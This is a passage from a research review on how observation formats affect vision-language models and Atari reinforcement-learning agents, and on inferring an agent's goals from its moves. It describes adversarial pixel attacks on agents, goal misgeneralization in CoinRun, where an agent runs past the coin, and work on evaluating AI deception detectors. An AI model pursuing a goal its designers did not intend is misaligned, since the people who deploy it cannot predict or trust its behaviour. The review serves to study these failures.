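Using photographs, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* that by the end of the vision encoder, a patch's activations contain little information about where in the picture it came from. The language model then works out the layout from the order of the patches, apparently using the corners of the image as reference points. Shuffling the patches reduced InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy at locating objects from 72.6% to 4.7%, but hardly changed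 its ability to name them. An image therefore creates much the same problem as a text grid, because the model has to recover rows and columns from a single sequence.

This also fits the success of the probe in *Grid2Matrix*, because the probe is designed to read a two-dimensional layout and doesn't have to infer each patch's position.

### Labels on the image

If counting rows and columns is the problem, printing their numbers on the picture should help. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) added such labels along the border and left the cells unchanged. The results are in percent:

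| Model and task | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, locating objects | 23.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, locating objects | 29.6 | 88.8 |
| GPT-6.1, locating objects in plain mazes without grid lines | 43.3 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, solving mazes | 13.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Sokoban in one reply | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Sokoban played interactively | 5.8 | 18.7 |

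The labels closed 48% to 82% of the gap between images and text on the mazes and Sokoban. This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed mechanisms, because the experimenters changed only the labels and both reading and play improved. Success at Sokoban remained low, so better reading didn't solve the planning problem. Grid lines helped much less, raising the 8B model's accuracy at locating objects from 13.8% to 23.3%.

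Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, put text inside the cells instead. Each picture showed a 15×15 grid in which some cells were filled, and the model had to copy the pattern. One version used printed dots and # symbols, and the other used plain white and black squares. The scores below, in percent, combine how many of the filled cells a model found with how many of the cells it reported were really filled:

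| Model | Printed symbols | Plain squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

Both versions are images, so the difference can't come from one of them bypassing the vision encoder. Levental then printed a 0 or 1 inside each square on three of the grids. Claude's score on these grids rose from about 35% to 80%, and Gemini's also improved greatly. Levental concludes that the digits harmed ChatGPT, but its listed scores rose on all three grids, from roughly 44%, 30% and 30% to 60%, 52% and 48%. Models may locate printed characters better because they have had so much practice reading text in images.

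Newer models still make some errors that depend on direction. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash copy large diagrams in which lines join circles arranged in a grid. The model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones, and it most often missed lines in the middle of a long horizontal run. Rotating the pictures moved the errors to lines that had been vertical in the original. The model almost never missed the same line in both orientations, so comparing the two copies can reveal most of the missing connections.

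## Atari agents under changed pixels and changed rules

Agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games can be even more fragile than language models. One agent scored 391 points in the game Breakout but only 4 after researchers recolored its paddle and the ball. Misreading the screen explains some of these failures but not all of them, because some agents also fail when software gives them the exact position of every object.

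### Learning from small gray frames

An Atari game's full state fits into 1,024 bits of the console's memory, but the agent usually gets only the screen. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard observation format. Software converts each 210×160 color image to gray, shrinks it to 84×84 pixels, and stacks the four most recent frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The observation is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

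A neural network turns these numbers into one output for each available action. Its first three layers scan the frames for small patterns, and the next layer combines the results. The network starts with random weights. As it plays, it receives a reward, usually the points it has just scored, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of

*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Here *rₜ* is the reward *t* steps from now, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as a point now.

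DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while PPO, A2C and IMPALA train a network to output the probability of taking each action. With any of these methods, the agent trains on only one rendering of the game, often for 200 million frames, with no labels to identify which pixels are the ball.

Researchers have tested Atari agents by altering a few pixels chosen to mislead them, making ordinary changes to the game's appearance, and changing its rules. The first two leave the game's state and rules alone, so they test sensitivity to format. Changing the rules can also change which move is best.

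### Pixels chosen to mislead

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, searched for the smallest changes that would mislead trained agents. Their attacking program couldn't look inside the network. It could only submit a frame and see how strongly the agent favored each action. For each frame it attacked, the program tried out pixel positions and brightness values, up to 400 times, and computed

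*D* = (probability of the most likely other action) − (probability of the original action)

If *D* is positive after the change, the agent now prefers a different action. For example, an agent might first choose to move right. If it then assigns a probability of 0.5 to left and 0.3 to right on the altered frame, *D* is 0.2 and the agent moves left.

The program also chose when to attack, picking frames in which the agent strongly favored one action. In Pong, these tended to be frames with the ball close to the paddle, when a wrong move does the most harm.

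In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An attack that changed one pixel in each frame it targeted cut the scores of all four types of agent by more than half. The DQN agent's score fell from 224 points to 13.7, although the attack changed only about six of the 535 frames in an average game. In another game, Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN agent's score from 10,000 points to zero.

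In Breakout, an agent loses one of its five lives when it misses the ball, so about six badly timed errors are enough to end a game. The agent may have read the other 529 frames well enough. The search looks for the most harmful pixels, so its results don't show the effect of a random speck. When Such and colleagues added random noise to whole frames, scores declined as they gradually made it more severe. With some exceptions, agents that learn action probabilities directly seemed less affected.

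### New colors and backgrounds

Ordinary changes to a game's appearance are better evidence about misreading than adversarial ones, which are chosen to do the most damage. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent that scored 302 in Breakout, then added shapes to the background. The shapes didn't affect the ball or the bricks, but the agent's score fell to 3 or less.

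They then trained a second network to redraw each changed frame in the game's original style. The agent played from the redrawn frames with no further training:

| Added to the background | Score from changed frames | Score from redrawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

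Let *f* be the original rendering and *f′* the changed one. The second network, *G*, makes *G(f′(s))* look like *f(s)*. The agent plays well again when it sees *G*'s output, so it must have kept its skill and had trouble reading the new frames.

Gamrian and Goldberg used the agent's score to decide which version of the redrawing network to keep, so the recovered scores may be somewhat inflated. But the network learned only from images of an untrained agent's play, so it is unlikely to have supplied the skill. It sometimes left out the ball or smudged the bricks, so the agent could evidently tolerate some errors in familiar-looking frames, even though one extra rectangle had ruined its play.

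Training the agent further on the changed game took as long as training a new agent from scratch, and sometimes longer.

Researchers have since built HackAtari, a collection of altered games that makes most of its changes by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced the collection with 50 variations of 16 games. It had grown to 224 variations of more than 33 games by the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025).

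The scores below, from that second study, are for agents trained only on the original game. Each score averages the middle half of an agent's results, which leaves out unusually good and bad games.

| Visual change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
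| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 0 |
| River Raid, new colors | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 1,476 |

The effect depends on which object changes. In Breakout, nearly every move depends on the paddle and the ball, while an agent can play well and mostly ignore the bricks. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all three agents did worse than random play after the recoloring, so their training was now hurting their play.

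### Which agents depend on the bricks

Before changing any objects in the game, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ones an agent relies on. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they traced the network's output back to the pixels that contributed to it and added up the contributions for each object. By the end of training, the bricks in Breakout accounted for about 60% of the total in DQN and the related QR-DQN, but about 20% in A2C and PPO.

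The researchers then recolored the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their points, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four. So the agents failed when a change affected something they relied on, not whenever the screen looked different.

The DQN result conflicts with that of Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, whose DQN agent did no worse with red bricks, though the score of another agent in their study, i-DQN, fell from 259 to 103. The studies trained their agents separately, and two agents trained with the DQN method may rely on different things. Beylier and colleagues attribute the attention to bricks partly to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN learns, and its settings can vary. The choice of color may also matter.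 If the agent sees gray frames, it sees a new color only as a change in brightness, and some colors change the brightness more than others. Either way, finding out whether a particular agent depends on the bricks requires testing that agent.

### Simpler rules, lower scores

Many HackAtari variations change the rules to make a game easier. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts, and one variation removes both dangers. These are scores from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, including those of people who played the same versions:

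| Rule or layout change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
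| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that play from pixels, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with humans.

The Pong result has the clearest explanation. The computer opponent moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so an agent can learn to follow that paddle instead of the ball and still win almost every point. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent, which is when the agent needs to know the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on this version and it averaged 18 points, so the altered game isn't too hard to learn.

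Maps of what the agent attends to wouldn't have revealed this, because they show that the opponent's paddle matters but not how the agent uses it. They highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to play Pong in the usual way.

In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, so removing them also removes a source of reward. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO from scratch on the version without dangers, and it scored zero there too. It also scored zero when trained from scratch on Donkey Kong without barrels. Random play never earned a point in either modified game, so a new agent had no reward to learn from. An agent that scores zero in these games may never have discovered the remaining ways to score, so its score doesn't show that it misread the screen or failed to recognize an easier task.

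In other games, the variation makes points easier to get. Random play in Asterix scores 219 in the original and 2,063 in the variation with Obelix. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues therefore subtract the random score before comparing versions. If *M* is an agent's score and *R* the random score, the performance change is

*((M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)) / |M_original − R_original|*

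For Breakout with a red paddle and ball, this gives −99% for PPO and +32% for people.

### How well people adapt

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues also tested people, to check that the changes don't make the games harder. They analyzed results from 128 people, each of whom practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played one variation for 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chase the player, and clearly worse with the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

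This supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder for a person. It is weaker evidence that people adapt better than agents, because people had much less skill to lose. In Breakout, people went from 8 points to 10, while PPO started at 391. In Boxing, people scored slightly below random play in both versions, so their steady scores don't show whether they adapted to a red player.

Everyone also played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice with the original, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the variation by having half the participants play the original again instead.

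When the cars in Freeway stopped, people doubled their score, while PPO lost most of its points. Practice alone doesn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If misreading caused all these failures, a cleaner description of the screen would prevent them. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested this with several formats. Some were masks, which black out everything except the objects. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks show each object as a white box, and planes put each type of object in its own layer. The semantic vector replaces the picture with numbers for the objects' positions and other properties.

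These formats largely solve the problem of recoloring. With binary masks, PPO scored 259 in Breakout and 256 after the paddle and ball turned red. In River Raid, its score fell from 7,958 to 7,850 with new colors. Part of this robustness comes from the format itself, because a mask shows an object as the same white box whatever its color.

Changed rules are another matter. All the PPO agents in the study by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues won normal Pong 21–0. Against the opponent that stops moving, they averaged:

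| Input | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gray frames | −4.4 |
| Object masks | 20.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 |
| Planes | 12.4 |
| Semantic vector | −21.0 |

The semantic vector gives the ball's position as a number, and the agent that used it lost every point. The agent couldn't have mistaken where the ball was, so its error must have been in how it used that information. In the earlier formula for misreading, the share of boards read correctly (*r*) stays at 1, while the success rate on those boards (*a*) drops sharply.

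Agents given masks did much better, although masks don't show the ball's position any more clearly. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that networks that scan an image tend to relate things that are close together, such as the ball and the paddle it bounces off. A list of numbers has no spatial layout, so a network can use the opponent's height as easily as the ball's. If this is right, the observation format affected which strategy the agent learned as well as how accurately it could read the game state.

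Blüml, Tatai and colleagues also tested SCoBots, symbolic agents that use decision trees to choose actions based on the objects in the game. The SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, and their score rose from 30 to 41 in Freeway with stopped cars. But they fell from 720 to 108 in Bank Heist and from 3,620 to 90 in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. They were also much weaker in some of the original games. In Breakout, they scored 21 both before and after the colors changed, while PPO with gray frames had scored 391.

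The Ms. Pac-Man failures are harder to interpret than the one in Pong, because object-centered formats can leave out the walls. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found that agents with masked frames did better than agents with gray frames in the original maze, even though the masks hid its walls. These agents had presumably memorized the maze, and their observations would not show that it had changed.

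Masking out the background gives an agent a cleaner observation but can make it less adaptable. In River Raid, the masks hide the river. When the researchers straightened the river, the score of the agent that saw gray frames fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the scores of those that saw masks fell from about 8,000 to below 3,000.

### Comparison with language models

Atari agents and language models can both depend on features of the observation that are unrelated to the structure of the game, such as the color of a paddle or whether the observation is formatted as a grid or a list.

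The likely causes are different, though. The Atari agent has learned only one rendering. When its paddle changes color, it gets no legend identifying the paddle, and with four frames of memory it can hardly work this out by experiment. A language model has seen grids, lists, prose and often images in training, and the prompt can explain the symbols. If it still misreads the board despite that explanation, it may be losing track of rows and columns. The Atari network has much less trouble with this because it receives its pixels in a two-dimensional arrangement.

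The experiments also change different things. Recoloring alters details within a format, whereas swapping a grid for prose replaces the whole format. The closest counterpart to recoloring for a language model would be a test that renames the symbols and updates the legend. *TextAtari* (2025) replaces the format for 23 Atari games, which language agents play from text. A network built for 84×84 frames couldn't accept text at all. PPO's 99% loss in Breakout and a language model's threefold drop between formats therefore don't show that the language model is more robust.

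An Atari agent is trained on one visual style, so researchers can redraw an unfamiliar frame in that style. A language model has no single original format to convert observations back to. Further training on one format, as with Qwen3.5-4B in *Agentick*, might make a language model more like an Atari agent in this respect. Testing the model on the other formats would show whether its new skill carries over.

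Language models that are told a game's rules still usually play it worse than agents trained on that game. In *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models played 20 Atari games from screen images. The prompt explained the goal and the actions, and the game paused until the model responded. Agents trained with PPO on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available.

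The models often misjudged which way objects were moving. Some, especially the weaker ones, also followed text from earlier turns when it conflicted with the current frames, an error that an agent without text can't make. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better. Running the same models on HackAtari's recolored games, with and without a note about the new colors, would compare them much more directly with Atari agents.

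### What a collapsed score says about the agent's aim

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues interpret the performance drops on simplified games as evidence that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong experiments support this well. The agent with the semantic vector had the ball's exact position and still lost, so it must have relied on something else.

A failure after recoloring is much weaker evidence about what an agent was trying to do. The Breakout agent of Gamrian and Goldberg scores 3 points after a rectangle appears in the background, but the same network, with the same weights, scores 362 when the frames are redrawn to look familiar. The low score therefore doesn't show that the agent was never trying to score. Whatever had produced the points before was still there, and the agent had only lost the ability to apply it to the new picture.

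The recovery doesn't prove that the agent pursues points either. If a network had only learned to move its paddle under a ball, regardless of whether this earned points, its performance would collapse and recover in the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the picture familiar and change which actions earn points.

Scores below random play can mislead an observer even more. In recolored River Raid, PPO earned a quarter of the score of random play. That looks as if the agent were avoiding points, although its training had rewarded only scoring them.

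Agents' behavior in Kangaroo is harder to interpret. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues note that agents favor killing enemies over rescuing the joey, which might be goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a different goal from the one its designers intended. But the game awards points for both, so an agent that punches monkeys and ignores the joey may be pursuing points in the only way it has found. Its score of zero in the version without monkeys fits both explanations equally well.

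## Why a misread board makes goals hard to infer

An agent's move depends on its goal, its beliefs about the board and how well it acts on both. An observer who sees only the move can usually explain it in several ways, and even a modest chance that the agent misread the board makes the move much weaker evidence of its goal. Watching the agent for longer doesn't always help, because it may misread the same format in the same way every time.

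### Goal, belief and skill

Suppose the agent in the 5×5 room is told to reach the goal square but walks to the key and stays there. It may be pursuing the key. It may be trying to reach the goal square but have mistaken K for the goal and G for the key. Or it may have read the board correctly but planned badly, for example by heading for the nearest object and then failing to find a way around the wall.

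*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides an agent's decision into a belief about the state, preferences over outcomes and a mechanism that turns these into an action. Failures in any of the three can produce similar behavior. The paper's experiments with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B suggest that misreading doesn't explain every bad move. The model moved through a 9×9 text grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, and answered questions about the same boards in separate queries. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way anyway.

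The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it name an action. It switched from an optimal action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct. The model could still have been wrong about something the questions didn't cover, or have believed something different while choosing.

To infer an agent's goal, world model or behavior, an observer has to know the other two. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a triangle. A planner works out behavior from a goal and a world model. An observer can work out the goal from the behavior and the world model, or the world model from the behavior and the goal.

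An observer of a language model often knows only its behavior. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast this with animals, whose main drives are fairly well understood. Someone who sees a hungry dog run to a cupboard can guess that it believes there is food inside. A language model's drives, if it has any, are much less clear.

### How much a move reveals

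A simple calculation shows how misreading weakens the evidence. Suppose that the agent wants either the key or the goal square, and moves toward the object it wants with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 covers poor planning. Before it moves, it swaps the two objects in its reading of the board with probability *m*. An agent that wants the key then moves toward the key with probability

*0.9(1 − m) + 0.1m = 0.9 − 0.8m*

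and an agent that wants the goal square moves toward the key with probability

*0.1(1 − m) + 0.9m = 0.1 + 0.8m*

The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a move toward the key supports "wants the key". The last column of the table assumes the observer initially considered the two goals equally likely.

| Chance of a swap, *m* | Moves toward key if it wants the key | Moves toward key if it wants the goal square | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it wants the key |
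|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 30% |

A 10% chance of a swap halves the ratio. At 50%, the move is not evidence of what the agent wants, and above 50%, a move toward the key is evidence that the agent wants the goal square.

Repeated trials help if the agent misreads each board independently. With *m* = 0.25, five trials that all begin with a move toward the key give a ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69.

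Now suppose instead that there is a 25% chance that the agent swaps the objects in every trial and a 75% chance that it never does. After *n* moves toward the key, the ratio is

*((1 − m) × 0.9ⁿ + m × 0.1ⁿ) / ((1 − m) × 0.1ⁿ + m × 0.9ⁿ)*

As *n* grows, this approaches (1 − *m*)/*m*, which is 3. It is already almost exactly 3 after five moves, and more moves would add practically nothing. An observer who ignored misreading would calculate 9⁵, or 59,049, from the same five moves.

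Real misreadings probably fall between these extremes. When Claude Opus 5 reported on the same screenshot twice, its reports differed about a quarter of the time, so some of its errors vary. But a model that always mistakes the column number for the row number will repeat the error on every board. A persistent planning error, such as always heading for the nearest object, limits the evidence about a model's goals in the same way.

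### Missing a goal and inventing one

Misreading the board can hide an agent's goal. At *m* = 0.5, an agent that wants the key approaches it only half the time, as often as an agent that doesn't care about either object. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the lack of a goal. The Breakout agent that scored 3 points after a rectangle appeared in the background is an extreme case.

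An observer can also credit an agent with a goal it doesn't have. The same study placed GPT-OSS-20B in rooms with a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model made few wrong moves, but 75% of them led toward the key. This looks like a desire for keys, although the model may have assumed there was a door to open. Similarly, Delfosse and colleagues describe Pong agents that seem to track the ball but are in fact following the opponent's paddle.

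### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Sometimes an agent does seem to have learned a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization only when the agent stays capable in a new environment but earns little reward there.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left and gets past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had taught the agent the difference. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that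 varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

It is hard to infer an agent's goal from its failures if the agent plays badly. An agent that keeps falling into pits will miss the coin even if it was trying to reach it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also tests agents on levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute lead to the same behavior. If an agent does well on those levels, poor general ability can't explain its failure on others.

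The coin count alone would have been a misleading guide to the agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and pits rather than from seeking coins.

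But getting past obstacles doesn't prove that an agent can recognize the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, since in training it only ever had to find the coin at the end. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave about the same values whether or not a coin was visible, as one would expect if the agent either didn't value the coin or didn't notice it. An observer needs evidence that an agent can see an object before concluding that the agent ignores it because it wants something else.

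In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if its goal were defined by color. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) found that shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%.

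They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and most agents still preferred the gem. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. This seems to be because a digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the green values alone. A pure red line on a black background doesn't show up in those values, so such an agent goes to the gem because it can't detect the line.

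To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and this relationship explained 56% of the variation. Much of the apparent color preference therefore came from how the agents detected objects.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices across many more pairs of objects. They trained 108 agents to reach particular colored shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability that the agent chooses *A* over *B* as

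*1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))*

Scores fitted to some of the object pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. In these experiments, shape usually mattered more than color. The agents' choices are consistent enough for an observer to predict, but this doesn't show that the scores measure what the agents want, because an agent that detects crosses more reliably than rings would also choose crosses consistently.

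### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function, a numerical description of what it wants, from its behavior. A common version assumes that the agent usually picks good actions and sometimes makes random errors. If action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′ₐ*, which the agent values at *V(s′ₐ)*, then

*P(a | s) = exp(βV(s′ₐ)) / Σ exp(βV(s′ᵦ))*

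The sum runs over all available actions *b*, and a larger *β* means fewer errors. The method selects the values that make the observed moves most likely. In the formula, *s* is the true state, and there is no term for the agent's belief about it. If the agent regularly walks to the key because it has confused the symbols, the method will assign a high value to the key.

Okcu and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B. It predicted 45.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves in new states, or 29.2% when they forced GPT-OSS-20B to act before reasoning. Guessing randomly among four directions would predict 25%. The method considered only the immediate result of each move, so the low figures don't rule out that GPT-OSS-20B had a goal. But values that predict fewer than half of an agent's moves are a poor basis for inferring its goal.

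Even perfect data leave some ambiguity about an agent's goal. Some of it is harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Two different goals can also lead to the same behavior in every environment observed so far, as in CoinRun, but an observer can tell them apart by testing the agent in new environments.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a problem that observing an agent in more environments can't solve. The paper models behavior *π* as the result of applying a planner *p*, which includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes, to a reward function *R*, so that *p(R) = π*. It proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. An agent that walks to the key might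 want the key and plan well. It might equally want to avoid the key and always choose the worst action for that purpose, or want nothing and follow a fixed list of moves.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the goal, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. This part of the argument is less formal, since simplicity depends on the language used to describe the planner and the reward.

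Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among an agent's possible failings. A model that always confuses K and G is in effect a planner that walks to the key when its goal is to reach the goal square. They conclude that an observer can infer an agent's goals only with assumptions that don't come from the behavior itself. For language models, one reasonable assumption is that renaming a symbol doesn't change the agent's goal.

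### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are accurate

Predicting an agent's behavior is difficult even when the agent doesn't misread the board. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent that is "grounded" in one environment will do in a new one. "Grounded" means that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the first environment are correct. They also assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that the observer can measure how well things turn out.

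In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure naturally. Treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 worked half the time, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 across all patients.

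The data don't show what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. They could contribute anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 to the difference, so the AI could believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. If the AI's beliefs can also be slightly inaccurate, the range in Bellot and colleagues' example widens to −0.55 to 0.88.

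Misreading is a failure of grounding. An agent that overlooks the wall in the 5×5 room wrongly believes that it can step right from (3,2). Bellot and colleagues' method can allow for such errors only if the observer can say how large they might be, which requires some measure of how well the agent reads the board.

### Whether an agent's goal is a fact about the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement can objectively establish that an agent has a goal. They criticize a definition under which an agent has a goal to the extent that pursuing it would explain the agent's behavior, and use the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

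Their first objection is that the definition can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse that wants cheese may look like one that doesn't. Similarly, an agent that can't read the board may look as if it has no goal even when it has one.

An observer may not be able to tell exactly what an agent's goal is. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. In the 5×5 room, the agent may want the key itself, a way to open doors or whatever is in the top left corner. Moving the key would test the last possibility, but no set of experiments can rule out every alternative.

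Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal. A mouse could find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese, much like the agents that found a yellow line through its green values. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't predict a network's task from its weights. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers normally probe a model's activations while it works on a task, and activations contain different information from weights.

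According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the related example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. Saying that its goal is to keep the room at 20°C adds nothing to saying that it is stuck.

### Whether a goal must predict behavior in every format

One reply, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behavior. Smith and colleagues take this view of beliefs and other mental states. There is some evidence that the approach works for language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better for more capable models.

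This reply leaves open how widely the predictions have to hold. "It wants the key" might predict an agent's moves on character grids but not when the same rooms appear as coordinates. That may be good enough for someone who only uses character grids, but people usually attribute goals to predict what an agent will do in new situations. If the prediction fails when only the notation changes, the agent's behavior may be better described as a reaction to the letter K than as a desire for the key.

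An agent with a fixed goal will act differently in a format it misreads, so it would be too strict to require the same moves in every format. A fairer requirement is that the goal, together with evidence of what the agent believes, predicts its moves in each format. That evidence must be independent of those moves, because an observer could otherwise defend any goal by inventing a misreading whenever a prediction failed.

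In the earlier example, suppose that each of two formats has an independent 25% chance of making the agent swap the objects in every trial. If the agent goes to the key in many trials with both formats, the likelihood ratio approaches 3 × 3 = 9, compared with a limit of 3 for one format. If it goes to the key with character grids and to the goal square with coordinates, the two results cancel out.

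Now suppose we question the agent about the board and find that the chance of a swap is only 5% with coordinates. If the agent wants the key, it must have read the grids correctly and misread the coordinates, which has probability 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. If it wants the goal square, it must have done the reverse, which has probability 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375. The behavior is now about six times as likely if the agent wants the goal square as if it wants the key.

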